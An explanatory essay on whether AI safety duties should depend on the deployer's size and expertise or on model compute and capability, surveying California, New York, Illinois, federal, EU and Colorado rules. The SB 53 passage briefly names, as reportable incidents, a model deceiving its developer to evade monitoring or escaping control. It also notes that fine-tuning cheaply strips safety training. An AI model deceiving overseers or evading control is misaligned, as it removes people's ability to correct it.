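# Should AI safety duties scale with the deployer's sophistication or with the model's capability?

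## What is the choice between duties tied to the actor and duties tied to the model?

AI safety duties are legal obligations to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, such as testing a system before release, limiting what it can do, monitoring it in use and reporting accidents. A legislature or court that imposes such duties must decide whom they bind and how demanding they should be. Duties tied to the actor depend on who is handling the AI, so a company with large revenue, many employees or deep expertise owes more than a small or inexperienced one. Duties tied to the model depend on the capability of the trained program at the core of the system, so anyone who handles a highly capable model has heavy duties, regardless of their size or expertise.

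Both kinds of duty are familiar outside AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, gives an example of each from American law. Businesses with at most ten employees need not keep certain logs of workplace injuries, so that duty depends on the employer's size. The limit on lead in children's products, 100 parts per million, applies whoever makes the product.

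### From the developer to the person harmed

Several parties usually handle an AI model before it harms anyone. A developer trains it and decides how to release it. A modifier changes another developer's model, for example to make it better at legal drafting. A deployer puts a model to use, for itself or for customers, often without changing it. The person harmed may be the deployer's customer or a stranger who never used the system. One company can fill several of these roles.

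Modifiers are numerous and varied. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, call them "downstream developers" and include individuals, academics, start-ups and multinational corporations. When they wrote, the model-sharing website Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently altered versions of earlier ones. Their definition also covers people who write software around a model without changing the model itself, for example to turn it into an agent, a system that uses tools and acts with little human oversight. Under that definition, many deployers are also modifiers.

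*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) defines an AI model as the trained parameters and their architecture. The chat window, content filters and connected tools belong to the wider system. A deployer who could not train a model still chooses the filters and tools, and so has some control over how dangerous the system is.

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learns during training, and they determine its output. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, making the model open-weight, so anyone can download, run and change it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that publication is irreversible. Removing a model from a hosting site stops many casual misusers, but copies remain on private machines and the developer cannot make anyone install a fix. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus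 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on additional data, usually a small amount. It can adapt a model to a minority language or a medical specialty, but it can also remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing.

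Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, distinguish this total from a computer's speed, which engineers measure in operations per second. Their example is an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. The European Union's threshold for its strictest model duties is 10²⁵ operations, which about 53,000 of these chips could perform in a week at full speed, or about a thousand in a year. The two quantities are easy to confuse. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe a proposed Californian threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a number "per second", which would make it a measure of hardware speed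 rather than of the compute used to train a model.

### Duties in advance and compensation afterwards

The law can impose safety duties through regulation or tort law. With regulation, a statute or an agency sets in advance what certain actors must do, and officials can penalise a company that skips a required test even if nobody gets hurt. Tort law works after the event, when an injured person sues for compensation. Regulation needs somebody to write the rule first, whereas tort law already places on everyone a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, as *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* explains (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024).

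Negligence is the failure to take reasonable care. Courts judge it by comparing the defendant's conduct with a standard of care, usually what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. Much depends on whether those circumstances include the defendant's skill. The victim must also prove that the carelessness caused the harm. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay even after taking every proper precaution. Courts reserve strict liability for special categories such as storing explosives in populated areas, and van der Merwe and colleagues think courts would hesitate to add AI development.

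Courts often treat breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, but complying with the statute does not normally guarantee that a defendant will escape liability. So a duty that a legislature writes for one purpose can affect a lawsuit about another.

Whether liability or regulation works better depends on facts about the actor. The economist Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), names four factors: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the whole harm, whether the victim might never sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability works well when the people running an activity understand its dangers better than any regulator and can pay for the harm they cause. It works badly when they are too poor to pay (judgment-proof), because the threat of damages hardly deters them.

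A small deployer of someone else's model does not fit this scheme well. It may be unable to pay for harm it causes, which is a reason to regulate it. It may also know less about the model than a competent regulator, which removes the usual reason to rely on liability instead. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), concludes that using both together is generally better than relying on either alone, since regulators lack knowledge and injurers sometimes escape suit or cannot pay.

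The United States has by default relied heavily on tort law to govern AI safety. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls advance regulation of the most general models "anemic" and defends negligence as the main basis for suits against their developers, but he does not think liability is enough. A developer that investigates and records a danger may create evidence for a future plaintiff, so liability alone can discourage research that society needs developers to do.

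### What each design measures

A rule that applies only to some actors or models needs a way to identify them. Such rules commonly use a threshold, which Bommasani and colleagues define as a simple decision rule under which whatever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. The possible quantities differ in what they describe and in how early they can be known.

| Measure | What it describes | When it becomes available |
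|---|---|---|
| Revenue or headcount | The actor's resources | Before any model exists |
| Research spending | The actor's resources and ambitions | From last year's accounts or this year's budget |
| Expertise | The actor's knowledge and skill | No standard number; a court can assess it after harm |
| Training compute | The model, through the effort of making it | As an estimate before training |
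| Tested capability, such as finding software vulnerabilities | The model itself | After training |
| Number of users | The model's reach | After deployment |

Sophistication, in this debate, covers both resources (money and staff) and expertise (knowledge and skill), and a deployer can have one without the other. Bommasani and colleagues discuss thresholds including headcount, revenue, compute, benchmark results and user numbers, but none of these measures expertise. They suggest headcount because small companies may lack the personnel to comply, which treats size as a proxy for ability. Size will often be a fair proxy, but three former safety researchers can form a highly expert company with no revenue, and a large retailer can install a chatbot that nobody on its staff understands.

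A training-compute threshold is also partly a test of the developer's budget. Heim and Koessler consider it an advantage that compute tracks cost, because this keeps the burden on well-resourced developers and spares small ones. Toner and Fist, reporting on workshops that two American policy institutes held in 2023, likewise noted that the largest training runs then cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a threshold at that level would automatically exempt smaller developers. A capability test ties duties more closely to the model, since it would catch a dangerous model that someone had trained cheaply.

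### Three things a rule must settle

Arguments about the two designs often run together three matters that a rule must settle separately.

The first question is whom the rule covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that would cover any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. That rule is entity-based, meaning that a feature of the company triggers it. The European compute threshold instead depends on a feature of the model.

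A legislature need not use the same measure to decide who is covered and how much each covered actor must do. Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as an initial filter for finding models that deserve a closer look from regulators, and they would let capability tests help decide which safeguards a developer must adopt. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a model could trigger duties covering the whole company, including how it vets staff or guards its technical secrets. The idea that duties "scale" mostly concerns how much an actor must do. A rule might cover every deployer but require formal trials from a hospital chain, while requiring a sole trader only to switch on the filters that came with the model.

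Last, somebody must bear the loss when harm occurs anyway. An exemption from a regulatory duty does not by itself settle who. A start-up too small to owe the government a safety report can still lose a negligence suit, unless the legislature says otherwise, and a victim who wins against a company with no money goes uncompensated. A proposal can look lenient toward small actors about which duties apply to them and be severe about who pays for harm, or the reverse, so two people who say they disagree about "small-business exemptions" may only be talking about different stages.

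### Which part of the chain each design reaches

In practice a compute threshold mostly binds developers. Deployers do no training, and modifiers do very little. Williams and colleagues report that fine-tuning typically takes less than one per cent of the compute used in the original training, so a modification that removes a model's safeguards barely changes its compute total. Duties that depend on sophistication mostly bear on deployers, whose resources and skill vary most. This division isn't perfect, because Ball and Ramakrishnan's billion-dollar rule is tied to the actor but covers only developers. They estimate that it would cover five to ten American firms, many of which a compute threshold would also cover.

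This makes a direct comparison of the two designs misleading. A compute threshold may apply to the company that trained the model and a sophistication rule to the clinic that uses it, so each will seem to leave a gap where the other applies. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports the criticism that the European rules for general-purpose models place obligations on developers and leave accountability for harm during deployment largely unresolved. Rules aimed only at deployers do nothing to stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model, and they apply to users who, as Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, can seldom detect dangerous tendencies that the model acquired during training.

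Moving a duty along the chain does not remove the difficulty either. Williams and colleagues note that developers cannot foresee every modification, while modifiers often lack information about how the original model was built. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* suggests that any division of duties should at least assign each one to an identifiable party. That is hard to do with open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear who should be responsible for the harm when someone modifies such a model for a harmful purpose. A fair comparison therefore has to follow one model along the whole chain and ask, at each link, who owes which duties and whether they could carry them out.

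### Four cases

Four invented cases make that comparison concrete. They all involve the same capable open-weight model, which its developer has published and nobody can recall.

The model comes from a low-revenue laboratory whose expert researchers chose to publish the weights, the only decision in the chain that no later actor can undo. If the laboratory spent a great deal of a patron's money on training, a research-spending test might cover it even though a revenue test would not.

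A two-person start-up downloads the model and sells a chatbot that gives health advice. The founders can write software, but neither has medical training or experience in testing AI for safety. If a customer follows the chatbot's advice and stops taking a necessary medicine, the company's assets might not cover the hospital bill, let alone damages.

A hospital group runs the same model for its own patients. It has money, insurance, lawyers, clinicians and an AI team that can test the system and correct its mistakes. Since the model is identical, any difference between the hospital's legal duties and the start-up's must come from the actor or the setting. If the start-up's founders were themselves doctors and safety engineers, the start-up would match the hospital's expertise but still have less money.

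The hobbyist has no customers. He runs the model on a home computer and connects it to a web browser, an email account and a program that can run code, then leaves the resulting agent open to the internet, where strangers can send it instructions. He has no revenue, payroll or research budget, so he falls below every size threshold. He may also know very little about computer security. If someone uses his agent to break into a stranger's bank account, the victim may never find out that an AI was involved, let alone whose computer it was running on.

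## How do current AI laws combine model size and company size?

California, New York and Illinois apply the same two tests in their laws on the most advanced AI models. Training compute determines whether the law covers a developer, and revenue determines how much a covered developer must do. None of these laws applies to a company that only uses a model, so the laboratory is the only one of the four invented cases that could have duties under them. The European Union and Colorado have also written duties for deployers, and they treat company size differently.

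### California's two tiers

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

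A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much compute. Fine-tuning somebody else's frontier model therefore does not seem to make a start-up a frontier developer.

A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies or people that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. The revenue need not come from AI. The low-revenue laboratory in the invented case would therefore stay in the lower tier however much it spent on training. If its patron controlled it, though, the revenue of the patron's other companies would also count and could move it into the higher tier.

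Frontier developers in both tiers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. The report gives the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer, none of which involves safety testing. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control that injures somebody, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

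Most of the law's safety requirements apply only to large frontier developers. They must publish, follow and annually review a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they test for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards they apply, how they protect unreleased weights and how they manage the risks of using their own models internally. Their transparency reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and about every three months they must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks of internal use.

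Compute and revenue determine which developers must write a framework. Capability enters the law only through that framework, in which each large developer sets and explains its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped to make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition doesn't cover a chatbot that persuades one patient to stop taking a medicine. Civil penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

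### How the revenue line reached $500 million

SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a bill with no company-size test that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Newsom objected that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" and that the bill's coverage didn't depend on whether anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting.

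His first objection would be a reason to cover more models, or to choose them differently, but the legislature covered fewer. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a September 2025 hearing, lists the changes that the bill's author had made to satisfy opponents. They raised the revenue line for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, removed foundation models below the compute threshold, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A developer with revenue of $300 million would have had the heavier duties under the original line but now has the lighter ones.

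The statute's opening findings state the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but add that models from such companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers it covered. Under the final law, the Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The department must consider how simple the definitions are to apply, whether developers could tell before training that the law would cover them, and whether outsiders could verify that a developer is covered.

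Those criteria favour compute and revenue, which the law already uses, over capability tests. The committee nevertheless expected that the department might recommend capability-based criteria. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, still lists which companies to cover among the design choices California has to make.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with a different scheme. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute. It also covered models made by "knowledge distillation", which means using a frontier model or its output to train a smaller model with similar abilities, if the compute cost more than $5 million. This was a rare attempt to cover models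 that are capable but fairly cheap to make.

Governor Hochul signed a replacement for New York's original RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definitions almost word for word and has no distillation clause. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment also replaced a test based on a developer's compute with the $500 million revenue test.

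The two tiers' duties are also close to California's, with a few differences. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement naming its main owners and contacts, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the state oversight office's running costs. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the portal for these filings opened on 10 November 2026, and that large developers have until 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, to register. Accredited universities in the state are exempt for academic research, however much compute they use.

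The penalty clause in New York's act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only where "a large frontier developer" fails to publish, report or follow its framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the clause sets no fine for failing to do so. The act gives victims no right to sue, though it does not affect their rights under other laws.

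Companies that only use, host or build on other people's models are not frontier developers, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The hospital group and the health start-up could run the same frontier model and have no duties under this New York act.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315. The version passed by the first chamber, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same two thresholds. Large developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027 and publish a framework from 1 January 2028. They must also hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, a requirement that California dropped. A company that grows past $500 million after that date gets 90 days before the audit duty begins.

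The Illinois law requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety, but no clause adjusts the developer's own duties to what its staff know. The fines match New York's and also fall on large developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

### Counting spending as well as revenue

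A revenue test puts a company in the lower tier if it has spent billions on AI but has not yet sold anything. New York legislators introduced a bill at the end of October 2026 partly to close this gap. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that it would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on developing frontier models over three years. They would have to report every quarter on how far they have automated their AI research, and state-licensed examiners would assess their safety practices. The state could also limit the compute they use for training when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.

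The main federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), uses spending and revenue together. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers, each of which adds to the duties of the one below.

Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a transparency report that includes risk assessments, and report critical incidents. A large developer would also have to publish a framework, undergo a yearly independent audit and register with the federal government. A developer would count as large if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. The thresholds for very large developers are $5 billion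 in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Those companies would have to retain a licensed verification organisation to continually assess whether their safeguards were adequate.

These tests can classify the same developer differently. Suppose a laboratory with no revenue and no wealthy affiliate spends $3 billion in three years and trains a model above 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 puts it in the lower tier. The New York bill would cover it in full, while the FRONTIER Act would leave it in the lowest tier because spending is not enough without $50 million in revenue. An industrial group with $10 billion in yearly revenue that trains one such model for $200 million is "large" under SB 53 but would be in the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act, unless its total AI spending exceeded $1 billion.

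The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule. The summary mentions no power to lower them, so if cheaper models became dangerous, Congress would probably have to act again. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend any frontier developer's work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, regardless of the company's size.

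The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still regulate deployers and users, so the bill would divide authority roughly along the chain described earlier, with Washington responsible for developers of frontier models.

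Obernolte and Trahan had already released a broader discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Roll Call covered. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The sponsor's summary of the FRONTIER Act gives no time limit for its ban on state rules, but that ban covers fewer subjects.

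### The quarrel over 10²⁵

In October 2026 the venture capitalist David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked another draft circulating in Congress. He called it "Anthropic-written", referring to the company that makes the Claude models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft treats models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models, a tenth of the level in the state laws. Sacks thought some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

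Much of his argument depends on the word "eventually." A legal threshold set as a number of operations becomes cheaper to reach as the price of an operation falls, and that price has been falling. Performing 10²⁵ operations takes roughly a thousand A100 chips running for a year, which would be expensive for a start-up but not impossible to afford, and newer chips do the same work faster.

Sacks's objection is strongest against a bill that imposes heavy duties based on compute alone. SB 53, which Anthropic supported, may answer this objection. A start-up that crosses its compute threshold must describe its model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a framework or risk assessments until it has $500 million in revenue. A legislature could lower the threshold to 10²⁵ and keep the revenue test. Start-ups above the threshold would then face only a few light duties, and the disagreement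 would be about whether even those cost too much. A small company's model might still be dangerous, as the legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings. The next section covers whether compute identifies dangerous models in the first place.

### The European Union's Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model against theft and evaluate it, including by adversarial testing. The presumption does not depend on the company's revenue, so a small laboratory whose model exceeds the threshold has the same basic duties as Google.

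The EU threshold is less rigid than the American ones, because a developer can argue that the label should not apply to its model, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The California working group's report, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the other measures that the Act allows the regulator to consider, including the number of parameters, estimated training cost, benchmark results and whether the model reaches at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to a model that the numerical criteria miss.

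Deployers' duties come from a separate part of the Act and depend on how the system is used. Systems used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness, for example, are generally "high-risk". Article 26 requires their deployers to follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This sets a minimum level of expertise for companies of any size. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a hobbyist running an agent for himself would normally not have these duties.

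Article 4, on "AI literacy", comes closest to a duty that varies with expertise. In the 2024 text, companies that provide or deploy AI systems must do what they can to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, taking into account the staff's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, and the setting in which they use the system. A firm whose staff know little about AI therefore has more to do than a firm of experts. The two-person start-up would have to learn about the risks of giving health advice because its founders lack medical training, and its lack of money would not remove that need.

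The EU AI Act also adjusts some requirements and penalties to company size. Small and medium-sized companies, those with fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover or assets, can file simpler technical documents for high-risk systems and get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test systems under supervision. For a breach of the deployer duties, the maximum fine for most companies is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A hospital group with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore be fined up to €30 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000. These caps do not depend on how much harm the breach caused, but regulators must consider the harm when they set a fine below the cap.

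In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, known as the digital omnibus. In May 2026 Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later. Most of those duties had been due to start in August 2026. The deal also extended relief for small companies to "small mid-caps", which can have up to 749 employees. The Commission had wanted to go further on literacy by removing the companies' duty and having itself and national governments encourage companies to train their staff instead. That would have removed the clause that most directly ties a duty to what people know.

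### Colorado's small-employer exemption

Colorado's 2024 AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, covered systems that make or heavily influence important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. It required deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme, complete impact assessments and publish a statement about the systems they used.

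A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees could skip those last three tasks only if it did not train the system on its own data, kept to the uses the developer had disclosed, and passed the developer's impact assessment on to consumers. It still had to use reasonable care. This exemption was more careful than one based on headcount alone, because a small employer lost it if it began to modify its system. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026, and in 2026 the state moved to replace it with a narrower law on automated decisions.

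The table sets these designs side by side. The entries for the European Union describe the 2024 text, before the omnibus.

| Law or bill | Trigger | Size test | Main duties | Treatment of small actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million, with affiliates | All: basic transparency report, incident reports in 15 days. Large: safety framework, risk assessments | Lighter tier for small developers; deployers outside the law |
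| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same | Same | As California, but incident reports in 72 hours; large developers also register and share costs | Lighter tier; main penalty clause names only large developers; university research exempt |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027, in stages) | Same | Same | As New York, plus a yearly independent audit for large developers from 2028 | Lighter tier; fines fall on large developers |
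| RAISE Act 2.0 (bill) | Developing frontier models | More than $1 billion of development spending in three years | Quarterly reports on automated research, licensed examiners, possible compute limits | Low spenders outside the new duties |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months: $50 million and $1 billion, then $5 billion and $10 billion | Reports for all; framework and audit for large; continuing outside verification for very large | Lowest tier, but still open to emergency orders |
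| EU AI Act, models | Presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations; designation below it | None for coverage | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | A small developer above the line is covered |
| EU AI Act, deployers | Professional use of an AI system, with most duties for high-risk uses | Small-company status affects relief and fines | Competent oversight, monitoring, logs; staff literacy | Lower cap on fines, but less knowledgeable staff need more training |
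| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024 version) | Use in important decisions about people | Fewer than 50 employees | Reasonable care, risk programme, impact assessments, public statement | Exempt from the last three, on conditions |

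## Do training compute and measured capability pick out the risky models?

Most of the laws in the previous section use training compute to decide which models need attention. This makes sense only if compute is a guide to danger, and it is a rough one. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. When researchers train models of similar design with more compute, the loss falls along a smooth curve, a pattern called a scaling law. Models with lower loss tend to be better at useful tasks such as writing code. Some of those abilities also help criminals, and people rely more heavily on capable models, so their failures do more damage.

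Heim and Koessler argue for compute thresholds, but they admit that compute is a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm. No one has found a particular total at which models become dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan recall that most supporters of California's vetoed SB 1047 defended its threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4 and its rivals.

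### Compute as a first filter

Compute thresholds appeal to regulators because they spare small developers and can be applied early. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, from the number of chips and the length of the run. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing how the model works. A developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold will usually get a weaker model, which reduces the incentive to do so.

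Under Heim and Koessler's first filter, a developer whose model exceeds the training compute threshold would have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess the risks. Heim and Koessler would also let the regulator require some precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, provided the developer could drop them once they proved unnecessary.

They accept that other measures track risk better, including capability tests and "effective compute", which adjusts the operation count for the efficiency of the training methods. If a developer's methods are six times as efficient as the reference methods, 10²⁵ operations count as 6 × 10²⁵. But someone has to estimate that efficiency, and developers keep their best methods secret.

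When a compute threshold decides which models must be tested, flagging a harmless model only leads to an unnecessary test. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because its developer never has to run the tests. Heim and Koessler expect other kinds of regulation to deal with some dangerous low-compute models. Much of the criticism of compute thresholds is about how many such models there will be.

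### Ability that the count leaves out

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. Models of this type also do better on many tasks when they get more time to think. That extra computing happens when somebody uses the model, so it doesn't count toward training compute, and a deployer can often decide how much to use.

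These models owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This follows pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, the standard view was that pretraining used about 99 per cent of training compute. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put the share used by later stages, or post-training, at 10 to 20 per cent. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing is consistent with these changes having contributed, but it doesn't establish how much of the gain came from either.

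Heim and Koessler would leave post-training compute out of the count. They argue that the scaling laws describe pretraining, that post-training uses little compute, and that nobody could remeasure a model each time another company fine-tunes it. But they cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. At the top of that range, a model pretrained with 10²⁵ operations could perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁶, which is twice California's threshold.

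Counting post-training compute toward the total does not close this gap. If post-training makes up a fifth of the total, a model crosses 10²⁶ only when its pretraining took more than 8 × 10²⁵. The rule would cover models that were already close to the threshold but miss the improved model in the example above.

Distillation creates a similar problem. A laboratory can use 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a large model, then use that model's answers to train a small one with only 6 × 10²⁴. The small model may still have acquired many of the large model's skills. New York's original RAISE Act had a clause covering this case, but the legislature later dropped that clause.

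Better algorithms weaken the compute threshold even if nobody tries to avoid it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in about fifteen months.

However, small developers may not get the full benefit of algorithmic improvements. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. His example, with invented numbers, is a technique that makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. If he is right, compute will remain a reasonable way to tell a hobbyist's model from a large laboratory's, but it is less clear that it can separate models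 trained with 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

### Disputes over what to count

A compute threshold also needs rules for counting, and Ball and Ramakrishnan list several hard cases. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written, so a rule must specify whether the compute used to generate that text counts. Large training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so some of the work happens twice. If models come to learn continuously while people use them, training would have no clear end. A developer might also use a covered model to invent a more efficient design, then use that design to train a new model below the threshold.

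Each of these questions has several reasonable answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that states will choose different ones, so that the same model counts as a frontier model in one state but not in another. They also expect companies to exploit the ambiguities and regulators to respond with intrusive audits that do not improve safety.

Legislators can address some objections to training-compute thresholds in how they write the law. The EU AI Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, count the compute used for pretraining, synthetic data and fine-tuning towards one cumulative total. SB 53 also uses a cumulative total. These totals don't capture gains from run-time reasoning or better algorithms, because those gains don't come from uncounted training operations.

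Regulators can also change the compute threshold, but it is hard to tell whether they should raise or lower it. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower it, as Heim and Koessler explain, while cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would exempt more of the efficient models that worry the critics.

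Heim and Koessler's remaining remedy is to combine compute with another measure, such as capability tests to identify the most capable models or user numbers to identify the most popular. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that compute will keep getting worse as a proxy however often an agency updates the threshold, though they concede that nobody has found a better trigger based on a model's properties.

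### Most Claude models fall below 10²⁶

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reports that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, in many cases considerably less. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the models below that level included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capability, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute.

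The figure apparently includes post-training. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish confirmed this on X. This matters because a total for pretraining alone could have left out a great deal of reinforcement learning. With post-training included, these models would be under California's threshold even though SB 53 counts it.

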